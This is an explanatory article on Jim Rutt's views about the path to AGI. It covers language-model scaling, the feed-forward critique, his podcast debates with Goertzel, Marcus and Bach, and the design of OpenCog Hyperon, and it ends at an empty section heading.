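# Jim Rutt on the path to AGI: language models, cognitive architectures and hybrid systems

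## What Rutt claims about language models and AGI

Jim Rutt is an American businessman and podcast host with a long-standing interest in artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can handle a wide range of tasks at about human level, including tasks nobody built or trained it for. In 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, he argued that a model of language alone would probably hit a limit. He expected more from larger systems that combine a language model with memory, formal reasoning and programs that evolve.

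Rutt came to AI from business. He ran Network Solutions, which registers internet domain names, chaired a chip-design software firm, and was chief technology officer of Thomson-Reuters, according to his biography in Clearer Thinking's *Large language models, deep peace, and the meaning crisis* (2023), an interview with the podcaster Spencer Greenberg. He also chaired the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico that studies complex systems. He now hosts The Jim Rutt Show, whose guests include people who design AGI systems.

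Rutt is close to some of those people and has been open about it. When the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel came on The Jim Rutt Show on 14 November 2023, in the episode *Ben Goertzel on Generative AI vs. AGI*, Rutt mentioned that he still held some AGI token, the cryptocurrency of Goertzel's company SingularityNET. In a later episode, *EP 334 Worldviews*, Rutt called Goertzel a good friend and disclosed that he himself is chairman emeritus of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, which the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach founded. Goertzel's own AGI project is built around something other than a language model, so Rutt has a personal tie to one side of the question and at least a small financial stake in it.

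### The terms

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) gives the example of a model that receives "I really like" and assigns a probability to "chocolate" coming next. Training on this prediction task is called pretraining. Developers usually then train the model further to follow instructions or solve problems. ChatGPT runs on models of this kind.

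Symbolic AI stores knowledge as explicit symbols and works on them with stated rules. Give such a program "all whales are mammals", "all mammals breathe air" and a rule for chaining statements, and it will derive that whales breathe air. It will do so every time, and anyone can inspect the steps. The catch is that somebody has to put the facts into that form first. A neurosymbolic hybrid is one way round this: a neural network turns ordinary English into logical formulas, and a symbolic program reasons with them. (Goertzel described trying out the translation half of this, with several LLMs, in the November 2023 episode.)

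Evolutionary AI varies many candidate programs or networks, keeps the best and repeats. Someone who wants a faster sorting program might start with a hundred slow ones and repeatedly make variants of the fastest. A cognitive architecture is a design for a whole mind that specifies its parts, such as memory, attention and planning, and how they work together. Bach built one, MicroPsi, to study how emotion, motivation and cognition interact.

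AGI itself is harder to pin down. Goertzel told Rutt that the field has no agreed definition, and he sketched a formal one, due to the researchers Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg. It scores a system by its average success over every goal a computer could specify, with simpler goals counting for more:

intelligence of π = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the system, μ runs over all computable environments with their rewards, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes μ, and V(π, μ) is the reward π can expect in μ. Goertzel objected that people do terribly by this standard, since nobody is good at eight-dimensional mazes. Most discussion therefore uses "about human level" instead. Rutt gave no definition in the Greenberg interview. He spoke of "real intelligence", which leaves some room for argument about what would prove him wrong.

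### The position of 2023

The interview appeared on 1 June 2023, but Rutt mentions Stability AI's release of its open language models as the previous day's news, which dates the conversation to about 20 April, five weeks after GPT-4's release.

Rutt's central claim is that "there's a peak to just how much you can gain" from a statistical model of language unless one adds the other things that intelligence needs. He hedged this with "probably" and "at some point", and did not say when the peak would come. He compared the LLM to Broca's region, the part of the human brain that produces speech. In this comparison, GPT-4 is a very good language organ, and the remaining work is to build the rest of the brain around it. He cited AutoGPT, a program from that spring that added short-term and long-term memory to an LLM, as an early example.

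Greenberg suggested plug-ins, which let the model decide when to call a calculator or a search engine. Rutt thought the reverse arrangement was more important, in which ordinary software holds the plan, sends the LLM a series of prompts and decides what to do with each answer. He was writing a screenwriting assistant that worked this way at the time. He said the next big step would be to bring symbolic AI and evolutionary AI into the same loop, each doing part of the work. He expected the result to be "fairly spectacular, even if LLMs are no better than GPT-4". This is a stronger claim than the one about a peak, because it means that progress could continue even if language models stopped improving.

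Rutt thought the danger of an AI that rapidly designs its own smarter successors was real, but would not come directly from LLMs. He took the consensus to be that AGI of that kind was perhaps 20 years away, and noted that some people thought LLMs could shorten the wait to five years.

Rutt predicted that LLMs would prove the biggest innovation since the personal computer of the late 1970s, ahead of the internet and the smartphone, which he regarded as outgrowths of the PC. He also thought people who objected to machine-written scripts overrated human creativity, which likewise produces rough material and then sorts through it. He was sceptical only about how far language models could go by themselves, for two reasons, one about scale and one about structure.

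### Does the cost of scale impose a peak?

Rutt credited Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with the view that returns to size were starting to flatten. Rutt himself guessed that each new GPT model had taken about eight times the resources of the one before and was 2 to 2.5 times as capable. At that rate, three more steps would take 512 times the resources and give between 8 and about 16 times the capability. Capability would grow as resources raised to a power between 0.33 and 0.44, so a tenfold gain would require between about 190 and 1,000 times the resources, which spending alone could not sustain for long.

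The arithmetic is fine, but the inputs are less certain. OpenAI had not published the size of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 when Rutt spoke, and there is no agreed measure of "twice as capable". For example, Rutt's favourite test was to ask a model for the ten most prominent guests on his show. GPT-3.5 got about five right and made up the other five, while GPT-4 got nine or ten right. GPT-4 is about twice as good if measured by correct answers, but at least five times as good if measured by mistakes.

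The bigger gap in the argument is that it assumes a unit of resources will always buy the same amount. Rutt said in the same interview that the cost of computing would halve every year. At that rate, the same money would buy 512 times as much computing after nine years. Better training methods add to this. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, from December 2025, put many different tests on a single scale and compared models' scores with the computation that went into them. It found that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year. If larger models benefit similarly, which is a common assumption, one of Rutt's eightfold steps amounts to about 14 months of better software.

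That may be too generous. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) retrained small models with the public recipes and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs 3.7 times. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or a bit less than a doubling each year. Their experiments were tiny by industrial standards and left out everything that happens after pretraining, so they probably understate the total. But even their rate, combined with Rutt's figure for hardware, would produce the 512-fold increase in under five years.

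The leading companies' own accounts support this. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, including some that set performance records. He attributed this to rapid algorithmic progress, as Daniel Walker reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

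A more direct way to look for a peak is to check whether models are still getting better at predicting text. The usual measure is log-perplexity, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over the whole text. Lower is better. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI's figures were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a later model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These figures correspond to a typical probability of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token. The differences look small, but GPT-3.5 invented half of Rutt's guests, while GPT-4 got nearly all of them right.

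For a while, the pretraining trend seemed to support Rutt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. But Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster.

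This evidence is limited because the test text is a small, narrow sample taken from OpenAI's own code. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the bend in the curve is an artefact of measurement; Mowshowitz doubts that but doesn't rule it out. Walker notes that broader measures of capability did not speed up to the same degree. Rutt's claim of a peak "at some point" could still be right, since it allows for any amount of progress before then. But the 2026 models undercut the evidence he offered for it, because the flattening he saw in 2023 was not the start of a lasting plateau.

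### Do feed-forward networks lack something essential?

Rutt also made an argument about structure, which doesn't depend on cost. He said LLMs are simple feed-forward networks, in which signals run in one direction, from input to output. In his account, they have no logic, don't change themselves, and have no internal loops apart from some tiny local ones. The brain is full of loops like those in a recurrent network, which feeds its internal signals back so that earlier states affect later ones.

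As a description of one pass through the network this is right. But an LLM doesn't write an answer in one pass. It goes like this:

1. The software cuts the prompt into tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers.
2. The numbers go up through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens (the step called attention) and then transforms the result.
3. The top layer gives a probability for every possible next token.
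4. The software picks one token and adds it to the end of the text.
5. The network runs again, with the longer text as its input.

Steps 4 and 5 form a loop. It runs outside the network, through the text, but what the model has just written affects what it computes next.

That matters, for example, when a model has to work out where five coloured balls under five cups end up after a long list of swaps. If it must answer at once, it has the same number of layers to work with whether the list has ten swaps or ten thousand. Writing down the new order after every swap makes each step easy, because the model only has to apply one swap to the last line it wrote.

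A few months after Rutt's interview, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal turned this intuition into theorems in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. (The transformer is the network design behind LLMs.) If a widely held conjecture about computation is true, a transformer that answers immediately cannot solve every problem of the cups-and-balls type once the input is long enough. Letting it write out steps helps very little if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, but a number proportional to the length is enough for all problems of that type. If the number of steps can grow as any polynomial of the length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. These include much of what people mean by logic, such as checking formal proofs.

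So the missing loops don't, in principle, keep an LLM from reasoning. The theorems show, under somewhat idealised assumptions, that suitable networks exist, but not that training will find them. They also don't guarantee reliability. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will get through a thousand steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time, unless it can catch its own errors. A symbolic program doesn't have this problem, which is a decent argument for Rutt's hybrids, but it doesn't show that there is anything LLMs can never do. His remark that the models do not change themselves also still holds. The loop adds to the text but leaves the network's trained connections unchanged, so anything the model works out is lost when the text is gone, unless an outer memory keeps it.

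Developers have since put the loop to work through reinforcement learning, a second stage of training that rewards a model for reaching good answers. Kaplan's figures, in Walker's report, give an idea of how much this stage can add. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were nearly identical at predicting text after pretraining, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was better at prediction than o3, a model trained to reason in writing before it answers, but o3 beat it by 149 to 137. (The companies measure prediction on different texts, and the test conditions varied, so the comparisons are rough.)

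Rutt could fairly claim to have been partly right. From 2023 to 2025, most of the progress at OpenAI did come from adding something to the statistics of language, much as he had said it must. But OpenAI added more training of the same network, with room to write out its steps, and needed neither symbolic nor evolutionary AI to get those scores. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), takes nearly the opposite view from Rutt. He holds that the many techniques in modern AI are mostly "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of text. Pachocki therefore finds the source of intelligence in the part that Rutt treats as a language organ.

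## Comparison with human learning: the conversations of 2019 to early 2023

Rutt's doubts about neural networks predate ChatGPT and grew out of comparing game-playing programs with himself. He could get good at a complicated war game after a handful of tries, while the programs of the 2010s needed millions of games, so he figured people must have some way of learning that the programs lacked. He worked through this idea in five conversations on his podcast between July 2019 and February 2023, and his guests supplied many of the arguments.

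The Jim Rutt Show released the earliest of these conversations, with Goertzel, on 15 July 2019. In *Transcript of Episode 3*, Rutt complained that he rarely saw deep learning projects feed knowledge about a scene back down into perception. People use such knowledge to work out what they are seeing, so a grey blur on a kitchen counter looks like a toaster and the same blur on a beach looks like a rock. Rutt thought OpenCog, Goertzel's AGI software, was well suited to this because its neural and logical parts share one store of knowledge. He also named real language understanding as one of the biggest barriers to AGI.

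Goertzel predicted in the same episode that combinations of neural networks and symbolic AI would be very big in three or four years, once neural networks ran into problems that need more abstraction. Instead, ChatGPT, a neural network with no logic engine, became big on that schedule, in November 2022.

### Rutt's war games and Marcus's case for hybrids

Rutt talked about the war games on 14 November 2019, when he interviewed Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had just published *Rebooting AI* with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. According to The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 25*, Rutt took up Advanced Tactics Gold in about 2014. The computer beat him badly in the first game and easily in the next three. The next two were close. He won the seventh, and said he had not lost since, in perhaps a hundred games.

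He estimated that by then he had played about 2,500 war games to completion, across some 200 titles, and had read about 200 books on military history and strategy. He later widened the estimate for games to between 2,500 and 5,000 sessions across 200 to 300 titles. He contrasted his experience with the hundreds of millions of games that a self-taught program plays. The actual number for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's self-taught Go program, was about 29 million, which is still far more than he had played.

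Rutt explained that he had extracted general principles from his old games and could apply them to a new one. Marcus agreed and gave examples, such as splitting the enemy's forces or attacking from the side. He also pointed out that Rutt had learned from books, which no program could do at the time. Modern language models have closed this part of the gap by training on far more military history than Rutt could ever read.

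Rutt also argued that reinforcement learning could only work in games with few options per turn. He estimated that Advanced Tactics Gold has at least 10¹⁶, compared with about 30 in chess and 250 in Go. His claim about reinforcement learning was already wrong when the episode came out. Two weeks earlier, Vinyals and colleagues had published *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019), about a program that chose among roughly 10²⁶ possible actions at each step and ranked above 99.8% of human players. But the program started by imitating 971,000 recorded human games, so Rutt's point about the amount of practice still holds.

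Marcus argued more broadly that neural networks learn statistics without building a model of the world. He gave GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, a sentence about a water bottle that breaks and loses all its water, and had it fill in how much was left. One of its answers was two hundred gallons. He thought the solution had several parts.

One was inborn structure. A baby ibex can climb down a mountainside within hours of birth, and Marcus saw no way it could have learned three-dimensional geometry in that time. Rutt, who has hunted deer for 50 years, said the same of newborn fawns. Both men also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no learning method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. Marcus inferred that AI needs some built-in knowledge, such as knowledge of objects and their persistence.

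The ibex is good evidence that inborn knowledge can work. The theorem is weaker support than they made it sound, because most of the problems it averages over have no pattern to find. Real problems have a lot of structure in common, and one general method could do well on all of them. The theorem implies that a learner needs some assumptions, but not that a programmer has to write them in.

Marcus also wanted symbolic operations because they are compositional, meaning that the whole gets its meaning from the parts. Anyone who understands "the shop is closed" and "Ann doubts that..." also understands "Ann doubts that the shop is closed", and can extend it to "Bob knows that Ann doubts that the shop is closed". Computer programs work the same way, with small modules inside larger ones. Marcus thought deep learning researchers who refused to use such operations were limiting themselves.

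The best-known attempt to write down common sense is Cyc, for which Douglas Lenat and his team spent decades putting everyday knowledge into formal logic. Most people in AI regard Cyc as a failure, but Marcus was less sure. He had seen it draw impressive conclusions about why characters in *Romeo and Juliet* act as they do, although people had entered much of the necessary knowledge by hand and the system had little connection to ordinary English. He would have added probabilities and more learning. Rutt asked whether somebody should start a new Cyc. Marcus guessed that it would cost $500 million. Rutt had written down a billion, and thought even that would be cheap.

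All this led Marcus to favor hybrids, which he argued researchers were already building without admitting it. AlphaGo used neural networks to judge positions and a conventional search program to look ahead. OpenAI's robot hand used a neural network to turn the faces of a Rubik's Cube and an old symbolic algorithm to work out which face to turn. Rutt suggested that neural networks could serve as something like the perceptual system of a hybrid.

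AlphaGo is an awkward example, though, because Marcus used it as his main example of a hybrid, while Rutt used AlphaGo-style learning as his example of wasteful practice. So joining a network to a symbolic program doesn't by itself produce a system that learns as quickly as a person. The war-game story shows a gap in learning speed, but a separate argument is needed to show that hybrids would close it.

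Marcus was cool about Rutt's other favourite, evolutionary AI. He saw potential in it but said it had not succeeded, because researchers start from the equivalent of bacteria and have a year or so to get somewhere. Human intelligence evolved quickly only because it started from a primate brain. Rutt took this as a hint that evolution should start from a library of existing knowledge. (An LLM is arguably such a library, which may be why he wanted to put the two in the same loop by 2023.)

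### What seemed to be missing from GPT-2

Rutt next discussed the subject with Joscha Bach in The Jim Rutt Show's *EP72 Joscha Bach on Minds, Machines & Magic* (2020), released on 17 August. GPT-3 was out by then, but Rutt had only tried GPT-2. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 72*, he called it an extraordinarily deep pattern matcher and suspected that something was missing. His test was whether a model could read every paper and textbook in cognitive science and work out which theories or experiments the field still needed. He didn't think a future GPT-4 would pass.

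Bach replied that nobody had asked these models to do this, and that he could not prove it impossible for a pure text processor. There may be only a limited number of worlds in which all the sentences in a library make sense together, and a system that finds one of them has learned something about reality. He also noted that GPT-3's learning curves had not started to bend. Rutt was probably right about GPT-4, but his doubt was about the whole approach, and OpenAI's later models have produced groundbreaking results in mathematics, which is at least as hard as spotting a missing experiment.

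In 2020, Rutt also estimated the cost of hardware for a human-level AI. He thought that about $5,000 worth of computers would be enough if symbols were the right building block. But he expected a messy hybrid, with very low-level and very high-level parts and converters between them, and guessed that it would need about a thousand powerful desktop machines, or a million dollars of hardware. He therefore saw finding the right design as the obstacle, since the computing power was comparatively cheap.

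### Goertzel between Marcus and the mainstream

Goertzel returned to The Jim Rutt Show in *Currents 072* (2022), six weeks before ChatGPT came out, to discuss his essay "Three Viable Paths to True AGI". He placed himself between Marcus and the mainstream. By his account, Marcus saw deep neural networks as little more than giant lookup tables, while the mainstream thought they needed only a few tweaks to reach human level. Goertzel thought they could be an important component of an AGI but were missing too much to be the whole of it.

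Goertzel's main charge against language models, in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 072*, was that they pick up shallow patterns. He borrowed an example that he thought came from Marcus. Someone asked a language model how to get a big table through a small door, and it recommended a table saw, as if that were a saw for cutting tables in half. A table saw is a bench with a blade sticking up through the top. The training text must have included woodworking manuals that explain this, and it bothered Goertzel that the model had the information and failed to use it.

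Goertzel tied this to a result from learning theory, that finding a short description of your experience is more or less the same as being able to generalise from it. For example, a table of every sum from 0 + 0 to 999 + 999 has a million entries and is no help with 1,000 + 1,000, while the rule for carrying digits takes a few lines and works for numbers of any length. He thought neural networks were storing something too much like the table, in a very clever form. Rutt agreed that a level seemed to be missing, and brought up his war games again.

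The essay's three routes to AGI were these:

- **Cognitive:** list what the human mind does, such as perceiving, remembering and planning, find a good algorithm for each job, and let them all work on one shared store of knowledge. This is the plan for OpenCog Hyperon, and Goertzel's own bet.
- **Brain:** simulate a whole brain, with far more realistic neurons than those in deep learning.
- **Chemistry:** fill a simulated soup with small programs that act on each other and produce new programs, and let intelligence evolve in it, with another AI picking out the most promising batches.

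Rutt liked the idea of the chemical route best. He had thought of it independently and programmed some toy versions, though he worried that ordinary computers do too little in parallel to run it properly.

Rutt was tougher on the cognitive route. He asked how Goertzel would answer critics who called it a new spin on old-fashioned AI, in which programmers tried to write all the rules by hand but found that the real world had too many peculiarities. The objection is also relevant to the new Cyc that Rutt had been keen on three years earlier.

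Goertzel answered that old-fashioned AI wrote knowledge in a logical notation, treated every statement as either true or false, and relied on people to type the knowledge in. He kept only the notation. OpenCog's logic handles degrees of certainty and tolerates contradictions, and the system is supposed to learn its own facts. He said a logical symbol can stand for a single pixel, so a logic program could in principle learn from raw images.

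This answers the objection as Rutt put it, since a system can use logic without anyone hand-coding common sense. But it leaves open whether such a system can learn from raw data as well as a neural network can. Neural networks had beaten other methods at this for a decade, and Goertzel offered no example of a logic system that came close. He pointed out that neural networks had also performed badly until they had enough data and computing power, and he bet that the same would prove true of logic systems.

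### Bach's case against the sceptics

By February 2023 Rutt was using ChatGPT. He told Bach, in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 083*, that it had written him a delicate letter of resignation from an advisory board, and that the letter was better than he could have written in an hour. But he still held that such models find regularities only in existing text.

Interpolation means estimating between known points, and extrapolation means estimating beyond them. If a child is 110 cm tall at age five and 140 cm at ten, a straight line between those points gives a decent estimate for age seven. Extending the same line to age 30 gives an adult height of 2.6 metres. Sceptics thought that language models could only interpolate between examples in their training data.

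Bach doubted that the distinction holds up once a model has trained on a large share of everything people have written and drawn. He gave the example of an image generator that, when asked for an ultrasound of a dragon's egg, produced a plausible scan with a little dragon embryo inside. The training data contained ultrasounds, eggs and dragons, so in one sense the picture lies between known points, but nobody had made it before. Rutt half agreed and said that critics overrate human creativity, a point he repeated to Greenberg that April.

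Bach thought that existing systems lacked something, and he didn't claim that scaling them up would be enough. But he reported that when he had brought supporters and critics of scaling together the year before, no argument against the supporters had held up. He could think of workarounds for many of the standard objections. If a model can't learn continuously, for instance, you could save each day's new facts in a database, retrain the model on them overnight and then clear the database. He was still impressed by how much people learn from so little, with such slow neurons.

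### How much does a new player already know?

Rutt counts war games in his comparison but leaves out nearly everything else that prepared him. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules of Go, while Rutt had 200 books, half a century of ordinary life and a brain shaped by evolution to draw on when he started Advanced Tactics Gold. Goertzel conceded in 2022 that evolution has probably primed people for certain subjects, including battle.

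Even so, the allowance for evolution can't be very large. What evolution passes on has to fit in the genome, which holds roughly 750 megabytes, and none of that describes turn-based computer games. A lifetime of language doesn't make up the difference either. Someone who hears or reads 20,000 words a day takes in about 400 million in 55 years, while GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, several hundred times as much. So Rutt was right that people learn from much less, although they also learn a great deal through their eyes and hands, which is hard to measure in the same units.

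But this doesn't establish a limit on what neural networks can learn, because a slow learner with enough material can end up knowing as much as a fast one. The inefficiency would be a real obstacle to AGI only if it also applied to new tasks, where there isn't much data. A trained model is in a much better position there than AlphaGo Zero was. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, Brown and colleagues found that the model got 34% of three-digit additions right when simply asked, and 80% when the prompt began with a few dozen solved examples, even though its trained connections stayed the same.

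Goertzel knew of such work and still saw no sign that these networks could learn from a few examples as people do, or even as a smart dog does. Addition is a poor test of that ability, because GPT-3's training data included plenty of it and the examples may only have made clear what the researchers wanted.

The AI researcher François Chollet designed a harder test in 2019, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule differs from puzzle to puzzle, so memorised answers help little. GPT-3 scored zero. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 solved 76% of a set that the organisers had kept off the internet, and 88% with about 170 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained it on practice puzzles of the same kind, much as Rutt had practised on other war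 games.

A coloured grid is much simpler than Advanced Tactics Gold, and o3 used an enormous amount of computation on puzzles that many people solve in a minute or two. But it inferred new rules from a few examples, an ability Rutt and Goertzel thought these networks lacked. The clearer difference is that Rutt kept what he had learned in his first seven games and used it in the next hundred, while a language model would need saved notes or Bach's overnight retraining to do the same.

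## Design arguments: what should sit at the centre of a hybrid system

A language model with saved notes is already a hybrid of sorts, and by late 2023 the big AI companies were building more elaborate ones. ChatGPT, for example, could pass a request for a picture to the image generator DALL·E. When Goertzel talked to Rutt that November, he therefore asked which part of a hybrid should be the hub that calls on the others. He thought the usual argument over whether LLMs lead to AGI or away from it missed the point.

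In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 211*, Goertzel said that OpenAI put LLMs at the hub and had them call other tools. He thought Google DeepMind would probably train several kinds of neural network together, including an LLM. His own project, OpenCog Hyperon, has a large store of knowledge at the hub, with the LLM in a supporting role. He didn't think any of these approaches was stupid. But he predicted that an LLM with added components would not reach human level, while a different kind of system might get there faster with an LLM attached than without one. He put the chance of AGI within five years at about 60%.

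Goertzel's prediction in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), the paper he and Rutt were discussing, covers chatbots and also LLMs with added tools, as long as the LLM does most of the coordinating. It excludes systems in which the LLM is one component among many, and future LLMs with a radically different design or learning method. Later models that reason in writing before they answer still use the same basic kind of network, so the prediction seems to cover them and would be wrong if one of them reached AGI.

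Rutt's position falls between the two sides. He preferred to have outer software hold the plan, so the LLM wouldn't be in charge but would still supply nearly all of the intelligence. Goertzel wanted something other than the LLM to do both jobs.

### The case against an LLM in charge

*OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) gives a chess example from co-author Alexey Potapov, one of the system's main developers. Suppose you ask an LLM to play chess, and it calls MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. This works until you add a slightly odd request, such as giving checkmate with a rook, or playing on two boards and moving the same type of piece on both each turn. The LLM doesn't track what is happening on the boards, and MuZero can't take the extra request into account. Potapov concluded that the parts need a shared representation of the situation and a way of making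 decisions that uses all of it.

The two-board problem has an easier solution, though. A chess program can score every legal move, so an LLM could write a short script that collects the scores for both boards and picks the best matching pair. The rook case is harder because the scores reflect the chance of winning by any means, so somebody would have to change the program's objective. Potapov is right that the parts need a common description, but a table of moves would almost be enough here. Hyperon is worth the effort only for problems where nobody knows in advance what the table should contain.

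### How Hyperon works

Hyperon's hub is a metagraph, a network in which a link can join several nodes and can also point to other links. This makes it easy to store statements about statements. For "Ann doubts that the shop is closed", one link connects the shop with being closed, and another connects Ann with the first link. An ordinary graph's links only join pairs of nodes, so it needs extra nodes to store such a statement, and these complicate every search.

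The developers call the store the Atomspace, and each node or link an Atom. They want it to hold facts as links, weighted by how likely they are to be true, and skills as small programs. It would also hold memories of events, with an index for finding, say, everything that happened at the same time or place as a cue. Images and sounds can stay in neural networks connected to the store.

Every Atom has a score for short-term importance, and the Atoms above a threshold make up working memory, the part of the store the system is attending to. Working memory has no separate container. The score behaves like money. Atoms earn more of it when they help with the current goal, and some of it spreads to the Atoms they connect to.

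The programs are in MeTTa, a language the team designed for the purpose. A simple one runs like this:

1. The store contains the fact that Plato is human and the rule `(Implies (Human $x) (Mortal $x))`, where `$x` is a blank.
2. A program asks for any rule whose first half matches a known fact.
3. The interpreter finds that the rule and the fact match if Plato fills the blank.
4. It returns the second half of the rule with the blank filled in, so the system can now add that Plato is mortal.

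Older logic languages such as Prolog do much the same. Hyperon relies more heavily on the fact that a MeTTa program is itself a set of Atoms in the store. Other programs can search it, look for patterns in it and rewrite it, and it can rewrite itself. Potapov objected to writing the system in Python because Hyperon couldn't reason about the Python code in this way.

Hyperon puts LLMs at the edge of the system. It wraps a neural network so that MeTTa programs can query it much as they query the store. The plan in 2023 was for LLMs to handle everyday common sense and translate English into logic, while a separate algebra program did the equations. Goertzel told Rutt that he could train Meta's Llama 2 to do the translation, and that Anthropic's Claude did it better than GPT-4 when he gave each a few examples.

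### Two sentences about old houses

Suppose someone tells the system that nearly all the houses on the hill are old, and that most old houses have a cellar. The LLM turns these sentences into two weighted links:

- hill house → old house, 0.9
- old house → house with a cellar, 0.8

The store already records that 30% of all houses in the town are old and 50% have a cellar. What share of the hill houses have a cellar?

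Hyperon's main reasoning system, called probabilistic logic networks, has a deduction rule for this. With A for hill houses, B for old houses and C for houses with a cellar, it is:

s(AC) = s(AB) × s(BC) + (1 − s(AB)) × (s(C) − s(B) × s(BC)) / (1 − s(B))

Here s(AB) is the share of A that is also B, and s(B) is the share of all houses that are B. The first product, 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, covers the old houses on the hill. The rest of the formula covers the newer ones. Half the houses in town have cellars, and old houses with cellars make up 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% of the town, so newer houses with cellars make up 26%. Newer houses are 70% of the town, so about 37% of them have a cellar. Newer houses are a tenth of those on the hill, so they add about 0.04, and the answer is about 0.76.

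An LLM might well have guessed "about three quarters" without the logic, but the logic lets anyone trace and correct the result. If a survey finds that only 60% of the hill houses are old, the system changes one number and gets 0.63, without retraining.

But if the links are wrong, the answer can be wrong too. The LLM had to choose a number for "nearly all". It chose 0.9, but if it had chosen 0.7, the result would have been 0.67, with no sign of a mistake. A program could catch some other mistakes more easily. If the LLM had reversed the second sentence, so that 80% of houses with cellars were old, then old houses with cellars would make up 40% of the town, which is impossible because only 30% of the houses are old.

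Even a perfect translation may not be enough. The rule assumes that houses on the hill are as likely to have a cellar as houses of the same age elsewhere. If the hill is solid granite, hardly any of them will have one, and 0.76 is far too high. Some part of the system has to account for the granite, and in this design that would probably be the LLM, since it handles common sense. The LLM, which was supposed to be the helper, is then choosing the numbers and also deciding when the rule applies, so it's no longer obvious which part is the hub.

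### Abstraction and self-inspection

Goertzel had two main reasons for expecting more from a metagraph. One was abstraction, which he still found weak in LLMs. He argued that people learned to form abstractions because these helped their ancestors get things done. For example, early humans who could anticipate a kind of animal attack they had never seen were more likely to survive. In Hyperon, an abstraction can be an explicit piece of the graph, so programs can vary it, combine it with others and test the result.

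Putting a metagraph at the centre may still be a good way to get abstraction, but it doesn't seem to be the only way. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had scored 98.5% on the first version of Chollet's grid puzzles and 95.8% on the second by November 2026. A system can evidently have the abstractions those puzzles need without a metagraph at its centre.

The other reason was that Hyperon can inspect itself. It looks for patterns in metagraphs and is itself a metagraph, so it can apply the same methods to its own workings. An LLM learns to find patterns in sequences, and its network is not a sequence. It can read program code, including the software around it, but it has no comparable way to read the billions of connection strengths that hold most of its knowledge.

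The developers wanted to use this to help a logic program choose its next step. Such a program usually has many possible steps, and most lead nowhere. With ten choices at each step, a six-step argument has a million possible routes and a twelve-step argument has a trillion. Goertzel and colleagues call the choice of steps the biggest challenge for their reasoning system and for every other logical one. They planned to let Hyperon solve easy problems, record which sequences of steps worked, look for patterns in the record, and use those patterns on slightly harder problems.

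This is similar to reinforcement learning for LLMs, except that Hyperon would store the lessons as explicit rules rather than implicitly in a network, which would make them easier to check and reuse. In October 2023 the team had a basic program that could search for inferences in any direction by brute force. It could already do some things the old OpenCog never could, but it did not yet have a way to guide the search.

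### Heuristics or abstractions?

Rutt had followed OpenCog since about 2013 and had worked with its old version, so he had his own opinions about what the centre should be like. One was that human general intelligence is fairly low-grade and consists largely of building heuristics, or rules of thumb. For instance, someone can catch a high ball by running so that the angle at which they look up at it stays constant. If they are fast enough, this works even if they know nothing about the path of a falling object.

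Goertzel replied that heuristics and abstractions are two sides of the same thing. A heuristic has to work in many situations, so it must sum up what they have in common, and an abstraction is only useful if it produces heuristics. He compared this to the correspondence in logic between proofs and programs. Rutt partly disagreed. He thought the abstraction could stay inside the heuristic, and that this was enough.

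The catching rule suggests that each of them has a point. It would work just as well on the Moon, where the player still wouldn't need any physics. But it doesn't help decide how far away to put the fence of a lunar baseball field. That requires knowing that gravity there is a sixth as strong, so a ball will fly at least six times as far. A hidden abstraction is enough to do the same job in a new place, but a new job may require extracting it and using it separately.

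Rutt's view is more favourable to LLMs than Goertzel's. If general intelligence is mostly a large collection of heuristics, with the abstractions left implicit, a trained network looks like a natural place to store those heuristics. This view also makes Rutt's own case for adding symbolic AI a bit harder to state. Rutt and Goertzel returned to the subject in The Jim Rutt Show's *EP 217 Ben Goertzel on a New Framework for AGI* (2024), where they discussed how to learn heuristics and why a large system needs to turn facts into procedures and back.

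### Rutt's other route: loops and evolution

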